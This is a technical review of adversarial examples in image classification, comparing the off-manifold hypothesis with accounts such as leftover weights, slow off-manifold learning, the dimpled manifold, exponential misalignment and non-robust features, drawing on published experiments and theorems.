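# Adversarial examples as off-manifold inputs: measuring divergence in feature space, and the limits of data augmentation

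## Adversarial examples, the data manifold and learned features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the right answer stays the same. Usually the input is a photograph, and an attacker changes its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see. A classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes) that had recognised the picture then gives it an unrelated label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. One of their figures shows photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labels "ostrich" after such a change.

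There is still no consensus on why this happens. One explanation is the off-manifold hypothesis. Natural images fill only a thin region, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible images, and a model learns only from that region. A small change can push an image off the manifold, where the model has had no training and its answer can be anything.

### Attacks and their budgets

*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces attacks on classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by editing the text of the emails. Spammers could change as much of a message as they liked, whereas in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they minimised the length of a perturbation $r$, subject to the model assigning $x+r$ to $l$ and the pixel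 values staying in their valid range. They found a very small perturbation for every sample on every network they studied.

The direction of a perturbation to the input mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations about a sixteenth as large, chosen by optimisation, reduced accuracy to zero.

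Most later work turns the problem round: it fixes how large a change the attacker may make, and asks whether any change within that limit fools the model. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the definition in its standard form. For an input $x$ whose correct class is $c^*$, the attacker wants a perturbation $\delta$ such that

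$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon ,$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$. In words: the model's top answer for the altered image is wrong, and the alteration is no bigger than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget.

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and L0 counts how many coordinates changed. The most common limit for small colour images is 8/255 in L-infinity, so each colour value may move by at most eight of its 255 brightness steps. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 image by that maximum moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74, so a limit is meaningless without its norm.

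The formula assumes that a small enough $\epsilon$ keeps the true label unchanged, but includes no test of this. The assumption is usually safe for photographs with a budget of 8/255, but it needs checking for perturbations along the data manifold, where a modest change can turn an image of one class into an image of another.

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. In this literature, the attacker usually works after training has finished, knows the network's architecture and all its weights, and may alter any pixel as long as the total change stays within a budget $\epsilon$. Serban and colleagues argue that small and large perturbations are equivalent for security purposes because a machine can't tell them apart. A real attacker often has no reason to stay within that budget. The budget is better understood as a tool for measurement, since it keeps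 the true label fixed and so puts the model's error beyond dispute.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels (how much a small increase in each pixel value would worsen the model's answer) and moves the image a short step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the step takes the image outside the budget, the attacker moves it back to the nearest allowed point, which is the "projection". The attacker then repeats the process. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) uses 100 steps, each a twenty-fifth of the budget. The search can therefore travel up to four times the budget, enough to reach the edge of the allowed region and move along it to a point with higher loss. PGD follows the loss gradient within the budget and makes no reference to the data manifold.

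A single PGD run with poor settings can fail against a model that is easy to fool. AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) reduces that risk by running several different attacks that need no hand-tuning. An image counts as robustly classified only if all of them fail.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget fools the model. Researchers can't search every perturbation, so they report the share of images on which the attacks they tried failed. This figure is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it. The bound can be very loose when a defence happens to obstruct one particular attack, so careful evaluators design new attacks with full knowledge of the defence (an adaptive evaluation). One standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

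### Where natural images lie

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, and so a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Almost all points in that space look like static. Natural images are also connected to one another, in that brightening a photograph a little or shifting it by a pixel gives another plausible photograph. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, give these as the two standard reasons for believing that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They also call the hypothesis controversial.

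Estimates of the surface's dimension vary. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. For a single class, Salvatore and colleagues get about 10 dimensions by one measure and about 20 by another. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, tried three methods on every class and got between 7 and 29.

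The estimates are made separately for each class because the classes may lie on separate surfaces. One can imagine morphing any handwritten 2 into any other 2 through shapes that are all 2s, but morphing a 2 into an 8 passes through shapes that aren't digits. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) tested this intuition by training image generators that can mathematically produce only a connected set. On most datasets, using one generator per class worked better than using a single generator for all classes, with the same amount of computation. The paper also found that estimated dimension varies from class to class. The data manifold is therefore more likely a collection of mostly separate surfaces with different dimensions.

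The figure of 10 to 20 may be too low, because several of these methods count neighbours. Doubling the search radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by about a million in 20 dimensions. No dataset is dense enough to show growth that fast, so the estimates come out low. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) built artificial images with exactly 100 degrees of freedom, and a standard neighbour-based estimator returned 34 to 40.

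Their method uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Close to the manifold, the direction that removes noise points straight back to the surface, so counting the independent directions gives the number of dimensions perpendicular to the manifold. On the artificial images, the method's estimates were within two of the true dimension. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, it gave 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, whereas the neighbour-based estimator had found about 14 for the whole dataset. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) confirms that the underestimate grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

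Errors of this size do not undermine the off-manifold hypothesis, because it depends on the codimension, which is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. The codimension equals the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the manifold. An estimate of 20 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 class gives a codimension of 3,052. If the true dimension is ten times higher, the codimension is still 2,872.

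Any small perturbation of an image can be split into a part along the data manifold and a part perpendicular to it. Haldar and colleagues use this split to define two kinds of attack. An on-manifold attack moves the image only along the manifold, so the result is still a natural image, while an off-manifold attack moves it only in the perpendicular directions. An ordinary PGD attack can combine both.

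It is hard to establish whether a real photograph is off the manifold. Kindermans and Staats point out that different lenses distort pictures differently and that compression adds artefacts. Natural images therefore lie near the manifold but seldom exactly on it, and an image is off the manifold only if its distance from it exceeds this ordinary variation.

### Features

The early and middle layers of a neural network classifier, called the encoder, turn an image into a vector of activations, and the last layer or layers turn that vector into a score for each class. The vector is the image's features, and the space of all such vectors is feature space (some authors write "latent space"). Szegedy and colleagues write the features of an image $x$ as $\phi(x)$. They found that the images that score highest along a random direction in feature space appear to form as coherent a group as the images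 that score highest on a single unit. This is some reason to compare clean and attacked images by their whole feature vectors instead of unit by unit.

A generative model maps a short vector, called a latent code, to an image, whereas a classifier maps an image to features. Latent codes and features are easy to confuse because the term "latent space" is used for both. The difference matters for experiments because changing the latent code of a generator that produces only natural images keeps the image on the manifold, while changing a classifier's features doesn't guarantee this.

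An image can also be "off the manifold" in feature space, meaning that its features lie outside the set that natural images produce. Such an image must also be off the data manifold, because every image on the data manifold has features within that set. But an image can leave the data manifold and still have ordinary features of the wrong class, and the last layer would then misclassify it with nothing unusual in its features. This asymmetry limits any attempt to detect attacks by comparing clean and perturbed features, including by KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another).

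The features of clean inputs should also form a low-dimensional set, because Schulte and Rügamer prove that the layers of almost any standard network cannot raise the dimension of the data. Yet the usual dimension estimates rise in the early layers, so in feature space those estimators get even the trend wrong.

### Augmentation and adversarial training

Data augmentation and adversarial training both add altered inputs to a model's training. Data augmentation uses alterations such as mirror flips, crops and random noise, chosen without regard to where the model errs. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the current model, for instance with PGD, trains it on the resulting images with their correct labels, and repeats the attack as the model changes.

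Some researchers count adversarial training as a form of data augmentation, a usage that goes back to Szegedy and colleagues. They observed that the input deformations then used for augmentation were highly correlated and came from the same distribution throughout training, and they proposed making the process adaptive so that it exploits the model's weaknesses.

This report uses "augmentation" and "adversarial training" as separate terms because its argument against augmentation applies only to alterations chosen at random. With about 3,000 directions leading off the manifold, random alterations may rarely come near the few that fool the model, whereas an attack searches for those few. If "augmentation" covered both methods, an adversarially trained network would be enough to refute the claim that augmentation gives little protection, even though it provides no evidence about random noise.

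### From pockets to the off-manifold hypothesis

In their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples more than they explained them. They called these inputs low-probability "pockets in the manifold" that are hard to find by randomly sampling around an image. They compared them to the rational numbers, which have probability zero yet lie arbitrarily close to every point on the line.

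Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, took the comparison with the rational numbers literally. They considered a classifier that is meant to separate positive from negative numbers, and that gets every irrational number right and every rational one wrong. It would pass any test on randomly drawn numbers, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to each of them. They then asked why a neural network would learn such a rule. The original paper had only briefly suggested that the high non-linearity of deep networks might be the reason.

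A pocket of this kind can also lie on the manifold, just as the rational numbers lie on the number line. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) came closer to a claim about location. It likened classifiers to a Potemkin village, which looks fine on naturally occurring data but is exposed as a fake at points that are improbable under the data distribution.

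By 2017 researchers were building defences on the premise that adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) lists several of these defences, along with two works that argued for the premise. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argued for it from geometry. Stutz and colleagues (2019) also argued for it, and added that adversarial examples on the manifold are ordinary generalisation errors.

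The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) reports that Gilmer and colleagues rejected, on experimental grounds, the assumption that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than legitimate data. There were also rival explanations that don't involve leaving the manifold: networks are too linear, they rely on predictive patterns people can't see, or the errors are to be expected of any model that makes mistakes on noisy images. *GeoDetect* (2026) still uses the off-manifold hypothesis, restating it for the feature vectors of models that handle images and text together. It argues that an attack shrinks the part of the vector that runs along the clean manifold and enlarges the part at right angles to it.

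The hypothesis can mean that typical attacks produce images off the data manifold (the weak form) or that attacks succeed because they leave the manifold (the strong form). If the strong form is true, an attacker confined to the manifold would mostly fail.

The weak form of the claim is almost trivially true. If 3,052 of 3,072 directions lead off the manifold, then a perturbation in a random direction has, on average, over 99% of its squared length in those directions. Random noise therefore leaves the manifold too, but at these perturbation sizes it seldom fools a classifier. Showing that adversarial examples are off the manifold doesn't show that being off it causes the misclassification.

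Testing the strong form requires an intervention. One can confine the attacker to the manifold and see whether the attack still works, or train the model on inputs around the manifold and see whether the attack stops working. Kindermans and Staats did both, using artificial images whose manifold they knew exactly. Defences that pull suspicious inputs back to the manifold also depend on the strong form, since they can help only to the extent that leaving the manifold caused the error.

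## Why small steps off the manifold can change a classifier's answer

A lack of training data in some region doesn't by itself make a model's answers there wrong. If a network's scores didn't change in directions perpendicular to the data manifold, it would give an off-manifold image the same label as the nearest natural image, and an attacker would gain nothing by leaving the manifold. The strong form of the off-manifold hypothesis therefore also needs an explanation of why the scores would change steeply in directions along which natural images hardly vary. Researchers have proposed several explanations. A rival account is that the network learns this steepness from the data, for good statistical reasons.

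### Leftover weights

A linear classifier with two inputs shows the simplest mechanism. Suppose the training data are the point (1, 0), labelled positive, and the point (−1, 0), labelled negative. Both lie on the horizontal axis, which serves as the manifold, and the vertical axis is the one direction leading off it. The classifier computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and answers "positive" if it is above zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the matching input coordinate. The second coordinate is zero at both points, so $w_2$ keeps its random initial value.

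Say that value was 10, and training has brought $w_1$ to 2. The classifier gets both points right, with scores of 2 and −2. But the distance from (1, 0) to the decision boundary, the line where the score is zero, is only

$$\frac{|2\cdot 1 + 10\cdot 0|}{\sqrt{2^2+10^2}} \approx 0.196 ,$$

whereas with weights of (2, 0) it would be 1. The shortest successful attack moves the point to about (0.96, −0.19), and 96% of its squared length is vertical.

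More training helps, but very slowly. It can't shrink $w_2$, but it keeps raising $w_1$, so the boundary approaches vertical. With the usual logistic loss and a step size of 1, $w_1$ takes about 22,000 steps to get from 2 to 10, which puts the boundary 0.71 away. Moving the boundary to 0.9 takes about 900 million steps. The loss is already below 0.00005 after 22,000 steps, and most people would have stopped training long before then.

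A single weight of 10 may look unusual, but an image classifier can spread the same fault over thousands of directions. For example, $w_1$ can stay at 2 while 3,052 weights of 0.05 replace the one leftover weight. An attacker who moves every coordinate by 0.013 in the harmful direction then shifts the score by just over 2, which flips the answer. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 0.04. The L2 distance to the boundary is still 0.59, so the weakness in this example is much greater when measured in the L-infinity norm.

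Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, an explanation that also centers on this adding-up of many tiny effects. Salvatore and colleagues object that linearity alone is not a full explanation, because one gradient step would work as well as many on a truly linear model, but in practice PGD's repeated steps work better than one.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that leftover weights make two-layer networks vulnerable when the training data lie exactly in a flat subspace. As Haldar and colleagues restate the result, some perturbation perpendicular to the subspace, with L2 length about $N(x)\sqrt{D/g}$ up to constants, flips the network's answer. Here $N(x)$ is the network's raw output for the image, $D$ is the dimension of the input space and $g$ is the codimension of the subspace. For natural images $\sqrt{D/g}$ is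 almost exactly 1, so the perturbation's length is roughly the magnitude of the output.

Haldar and colleagues accept this for networks that stop training before full convergence, as all real ones do, but they deny that it is the main cause. At full convergence, the leftover weights are negligible relative to the rest. In their simulations, starting from smaller weights or adding weight decay (a penalty that shrinks all weights during training) made the networks only slightly more robust.

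### The dimension gap

Their own theorem concerns networks that have finished training, so it needs another source for the off-manifold weights. They find it in small differences between groups of images. In their model the data form $k$ clusters, each with a label of +1 or −1, and an observed input is

$$\tilde{x} = Mx + \zeta^{(r)} + \omega .$$

The signal $x$ has only $d$ dimensions, and the matrix $M$ places it in the $D$-dimensional input space without distorting distances. The vector $\zeta^{(r)}$ is a random shift that every member of cluster $r$ shares, with variance $\tau^2$ in each coordinate, and $\omega$ is a little noise. Part of the shift points off the manifold. Because that part is the same for the whole cluster, a network can use it as a constant that moves the score toward the correct class, and training to convergence does not remove the weights that respond to it.

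The network has two layers with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Gradient descent trains both layers on clean data until the weights point in the same direction as a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The cluster centres must have length $\sqrt{d}$ and be nearly at right angles to one another, and the spread within a cluster must stay below $\sqrt{2}\ln d$. The noise must have length at most 1, and the shifts must be large enough to dominate some error terms.

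Under these conditions the network classifies new inputs of the same type correctly with high probability. Yet there is also, with high probability, a purely off-manifold perturbation $z_\perp$ that flips its answer, with size at most of the order

$$\|z_\perp\|_2 = O\!\left(\frac{d}{c\sqrt{k g \tau^2}}\right), \qquad \|z_\perp\|_\infty = O\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{2\log 2g}}{c\,g\,\tau}\right),$$

where $g = D - d$ is the dimension gap and $c$ is the share of clusters carrying the rarer label. The assumptions make $\tau^2$ shrink roughly as $d/D$. As the gap grows, the L-infinity bound then goes to zero, while the L2 bound falls and levels off. The matching L2 bound for a perturbation along the manifold ends up about the same or a bit smaller. So an attacker who counts cost in L2 gets no reason from this theorem to leave the manifold. The case for off-manifold attacks being cheap is a case about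 L-infinity.

The assumptions are also stronger than they look. With the constants as printed, the condition on the shifts requires $g\tau^2$ to exceed about 2,900 even with two clusters. Since $g\tau^2$ is at most on the order of $d$, this suggests that the data must have thousands of intrinsic dimensions, while natural images seem to have tens, or at most a few hundred. It seems best to treat the theorem as describing a trend and to rely mainly on the experiments.

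One experiment added a plain grey border to handwritten digits. A border three pixels wide raises the input dimension from 784 to 1,156 but adds no information about the digit. As the border widened, the L2 perturbation needed to ruin accuracy shrank and then levelled off, consistent with the theorem. Another experiment trained networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed (29 at the lowest resolution, 31 at the highest) and accuracy stayed at about 99%, but vulnerability to L-infinity attacks rose with resolution. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the largest images have 25 times as many pixel values as the smallest, so the same L-infinity budget lets an attacker move five times as far in L2. The border experiment does not depend on this effect because it also measured attacks in L2.

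### Slow learning in low-variance directions

*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) concedes that compressing the data with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions of greatest variance, fails to make classifiers robust in practice. If surplus dimensions cause the weakness, removing them should have cured it.

They answer this by loosening the meaning of "off-manifold". On-manifold directions become those in which the data vary a lot, and off-manifold directions become those in which the data vary little, though these may still carry information. Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies enormously and is enough to classify most of them, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest hummingbirds. For those, the classifier has to learn to use the presence of a beak, which hardly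 varies within each class.

Gradient descent learns the beak late. How sharply the loss curves along a weight depends on the variance of the matching input, and the step size has to be small enough for the most sharply curved direction or training becomes unstable. That same small step is then far too timid in the flat directions. For logistic regression and for a two-layer linear network, the paper proves that getting within $\delta$ of the best weights takes a number of steps of order

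$$\log\frac{1}{\delta} \ \text{ on the manifold}, \qquad \left(\frac{\sigma_\parallel}{\sigma_\perp}\right)^{2}\log\frac{1}{\delta} \ \text{ off it},$$

where $\sigma_\parallel$ and $\sigma_\perp$ are the standard deviations of the data in the two kinds of direction. If the data vary 100 times as much along the manifold as across it, the off-manifold weights need 10,000 times as many steps.

This weakness barely shows in the training loss. Learning the high-variance directions alone quickly lowers the loss to a floor proportional to the overlap between the two classes along the manifold. In the paper's model, the classes are boxes that overlap by some fraction in each of $d$ dimensions, so the total overlap is that fraction to the power $d$. With an overlap of one half in each of 20 dimensions, the total is about one in a million. Training then looks complete although the network has barely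 begun to learn the directions that would give it a safe margin. If the classes don't overlap, the on-manifold directions are enough for a robust classifier, and this mechanism should create no weakness.

Second-order optimisers scale each step by the local curvature, so they avoid this problem. The paper tested the idea by training small convolutional networks for 1,000 passes over the data, once with Adam, a common first-order optimiser, and once with Adam plus KFAC, which approximates second-order steps with less computation. On handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), the training loss was close to zero after about ten passes and test accuracy stayed flat after that. Robust accuracy kept rising for the rest of the run, and rose much faster with KFAC. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, which is very large, the second-order networks reached about 80% robust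 accuracy on digits and 40% on clothing, with no adversarial training. An earlier figure for a normally trained digit classifier at that budget was 3.5%. On CIFAR-10, the paper used only Adam because computing power was limited, and 4,000 passes gave about 60% robust accuracy at 8/255. Normally trained networks usually score 0% at that budget, and the adversarially trained network that the paper cites for comparison scores 47%.

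The 2024 paper reports better robustness than adversarial training without using it, which is reason to suspect that its only attack, PGD, was too weak. When training continues long after the loss is near zero, the network's scores keep growing, its probability for the correct class gets extremely close to 1, and the gradient that PGD follows can become too small for the computer to represent. PGD then fails even if successful perturbations are nearby. This would make robust accuracy appear to climb during long training, and to climb sooner under a faster optimiser. Testing with AutoAttack, or with an attack on the raw scores, could distinguish real robustness from this failure of PGD. The theorems are sound for the simple models they cover, and the direction of the experimental effect is plausible, but the reported robust accuracies could be well above the true ones.

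In the journal version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) still conclude that longer training or second-order optimisation significantly improves robustness. But they also still find no benefit for networks with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations and is used in most image classifiers. They attribute this to a different implicit bias, towards equal margins on all examples rather than the largest possible margin. If that is right, slow convergence can't be the main reason standard image classifiers are fragile, because those networks would stay fragile however long they trained.

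### The dimpled manifold

In the mechanisms described so far, steep slopes off the manifold remain because training fails to remove them. Shamir and colleagues argue instead that training makes use of these slopes.

"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" represents images as a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, with red and blue clusters arranged on it in a chessboard pattern. A network trained on such data learned a decision boundary that lay almost flat along the sheet, sagging slightly below the red clusters and rising slightly above the blue ones, rather than forming vertical walls between them. In the paper's account, the boundary first moves close to the whole manifold, in a fast phase called clinging, and then slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training example on its correct side. Shallow dimples are easier to form than walls, and a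 steep slope in the classifier's output perpendicular to the sheet makes them easier still, because even a shallow dimple then gives a confident answer.

On this account, an adversarial example lies just past the decision boundary, a tiny distance away in a direction perpendicular to the image manifold. This also explains why the perturbation that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole doesn't look green, because it is perpendicular to the direction in which the guacamole images lie. A random perpendicular direction in 3,072 dimensions changes each pixel value by only about 0.018 per unit of length, which looks like faint static to a person.

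The evidence for the two phases is good in toy settings. With a line of data in a plane, or a plane of data in three-dimensional space, one can watch the boundary cling to the data and then form dimples. A boundary in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions can't be drawn, so Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary while a 50-layer network trained. The distance fell sharply in the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model but doesn't show whether the boundary has dimples, and other explanations would fit too. The distance to a boundary is roughly the score divided by its slope, so anything that steepens the slope early in training produces the same curve.

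The toy experiments also depend on leftover weights more than they seem to. If the sheet of data passes through the origin, gradient descent can't change the components of the first-layer weights perpendicular to the sheet, for the same reason that it couldn't change $w_2$ in the two-point example. A two-layer network can therefore make its dimples only by recombining the random slopes it had at initialisation. Real images don't lie exactly in a flat sheet, and the constraint is looser in deeper networks.

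In the dimpled manifold model, adversarial training only deepens the dimples, because the altered images thicken the manifold and the boundary has to bend further to get around them. Shamir and colleagues expect random noise to have a similar effect, since nearly all of it points off the manifold. The slow-learning account has the same implication, because noise raises the variance in the directions that gradient descent neglects. Shamir and colleagues say their model does not explain why a perturbation computed for one network so often fools another with a different architecture and different random initial weights.

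### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues look at the problem from the other end. They ask how much of image space a network gives to a class, wherever natural images happen to lie. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class with a probability above 0.9. To draw samples from it, they start from uniform random noise and follow the gradient until the network is that confident. They then measure how widely the samples spread, mainly by the participation ratio

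$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and 3,072 if it is equal in every direction of CIFAR-10's input space.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set of images assigned to one class had about 3,060 dimensions, while natural images of one class had about 10. The mismatch is worse for larger images. In a standard ImageNet classifier, the set for one class covers over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. For CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, the figure was over 135,000, and it was no different when the caption was gibberish. Because volume generally grows exponentially with dimension, the network calls exponentially more images a cat than a person would, which is why the mismatch is called exponential misalignment.

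If a class fills nearly the whole space, then any image must be close to it. To make this precise, the paper replaces the perceptual manifold by a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random, and derives the expected squared distance to it from a random point $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\partial\mathcal{E}\|^2 \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R_{\mathrm{eff}}\right\}^2 .$$

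The 6 appears because the mean squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/6. Each of the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent contributes that much. The last term covers the case where the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge, where $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the ellipsoid's average radius. In 3,072 dimensions, the first term is 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. With both terms, the squared distance in the paper's simulations falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of 7, four times what a budget of 8/255 allows in L2, so the toy model shows the direction of the effect but doesn't by itself produce an imperceptible attack.

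The main test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks from a public leaderboard of robust models. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds that were farther from random noise, although nobody had trained them to reduce this dimension. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of around 250. For a few classes in those networks, it fell to between 80 and 140, and the samples began to look like horses, dogs and deer. Almost all other samples looked like noise.

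The correlation is striking, but the causal explanation is less certain. The set of inputs above a confidence threshold has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, since a small enough step in any direction keeps the confidence above the threshold. Networks differ in how evenly the samples spread across those dimensions. The samples start as uniform noise, which has a participation ratio near 3,072. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change to the noise is enough for the network to classify it confidently as a cat, and the finished sample is still nearly the original noise. Fragility could therefore cause the high measured dimension just as easily as high dimension could cause fragility. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurements starting from natural images, and the results closely tracked those from noise. This makes the distances more relevant to real attacks but doesn't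 establish the direction of causation.

Their account does not require the attacker to leave the data manifold. They consider the off-manifold hypothesis incomplete because adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues had already called the assumption questionable for the same reason in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), and *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) examines how much of the damage on-manifold examples cause.

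### Predictive features that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposes that a network's response to an adversarial perturbation is often a correct reading of real evidence, whereas the mechanisms above all treat it as a mistake. On this view, natural images contain faint patterns that correlate with the label but that people don't notice. A network trained only for accuracy will use them. An attacker who adds the faint pattern of a cat to a picture of a dog gives the network evidence for "cat" that is good by the standard it was trained on.

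For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is a function $f$ of the image, and it is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \geq \rho$ for some positive $\rho$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma .$$

A non-robust feature is one that is useful but fails this second condition for every $\gamma \geq 0$.

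The best evidence is a relabelling experiment. Researchers perturb each training image slightly until a trained network misclassifies it, then label it with the network's wrong answer. A dog that the network now calls a cat is labelled "cat". They then train a new network on these images, whose labels all look wrong to a human, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment on CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10%. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new network got 62.0% of the test images right. A harsher version moved every class to the next one in the list, so that all the dogs, for instance, had the same wrong label. A network that learned what dogs look like would then get the dogs in the test set wrong. The new network still scored 33.4%. It must have learned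 about cats from something in the perturbations, since it had never seen a picture of a cat labelled "cat".

The most direct explanation for why attacks transfer between networks is that networks trained on the same data learn the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that adds one of these patterns will fool them all.

Nakkiran replied in 2019 that some adversarial examples are just bugs, and gave a way to make them. The method searches for a perturbation that fools one network while a group of others, trained identically from different random starts, still classify the image correctly. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a new network trained on relabelled images of this kind reached 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones, both about the level of guessing. If every adversarial perturbation carried real features, the network would have learned something from these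 images too.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection, about what should count as a feature. They point out that a meaningless mark planted in the training images can also predict the label without being informative about the world. Following the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, they built datasets containing only robust or only non-robust features and used them to train encoders in four ways: ordinary supervised learning, and three methods that use no labels (matching altered copies of an image, filling in missing patches, and removing noise). They scored each encoder by how well a simple linear classifier performed on its features, as a fraction of what the same method achieves when trained on natural images. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, robust features kept 0.791 of the performance and non-robust features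 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. Similarly, attacks transferred well between three different architectures with supervised training, but poorly between training methods even when the architecture was the same.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but does not overturn it. A pattern that predicts labels on new test images is statistically real, whether or not a network trained without labels would learn it. But the result is evidence against the idea that these patterns belong to the images alone, independent of the network learning them. It is also consistent with the failure of a companion claim, that normal training on a dataset of purely robust features produces a robust network. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a network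 had a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network that supplied the features.

Crawford and colleagues also measured how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. For each successful attack on one network, they ran the clean and perturbed images through four others, identical except for their random starting weights. They compared the averaged outputs for the two images using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure built from KL divergence, and divided the result by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved. A value near 1 means the other networks' outputs also change class, while a value near 0 means the attack exploits a quirk of one network. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.1, for ordinary training and for sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains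 the network to tolerate small changes in its own weights.

| Budget (L-infinity) | Bugs, ordinary training | Bugs, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs make up most of the adversarial examples found at the smallest budget and almost none of those found at the standard one. These shares describe only what a 100-step targeted PGD attack finds, however. At 8/255 there may be many bugs closer to the image that the attack passes over as it keeps raising the target class's score. Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, 86% of examples built as bugs went back to their correct label, while 95% of ordinary attacks kept the attacker's label.

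### Where the accounts conflict and where both can hold

Leftover weights come from a random draw, and two independent draws in thousands of dimensions point in unrelated directions. An attack that exploits one network's leftover weights should therefore fail on separately trained networks, and it would count as a bug by Crawford and colleagues' measure. Given these numbers, leftover weights could account for many of the successful attacks at 1/255 but hardly any of those that PGD finds at 8/255. The attacks that work at the larger budget exploit something that separately trained networks have in common.

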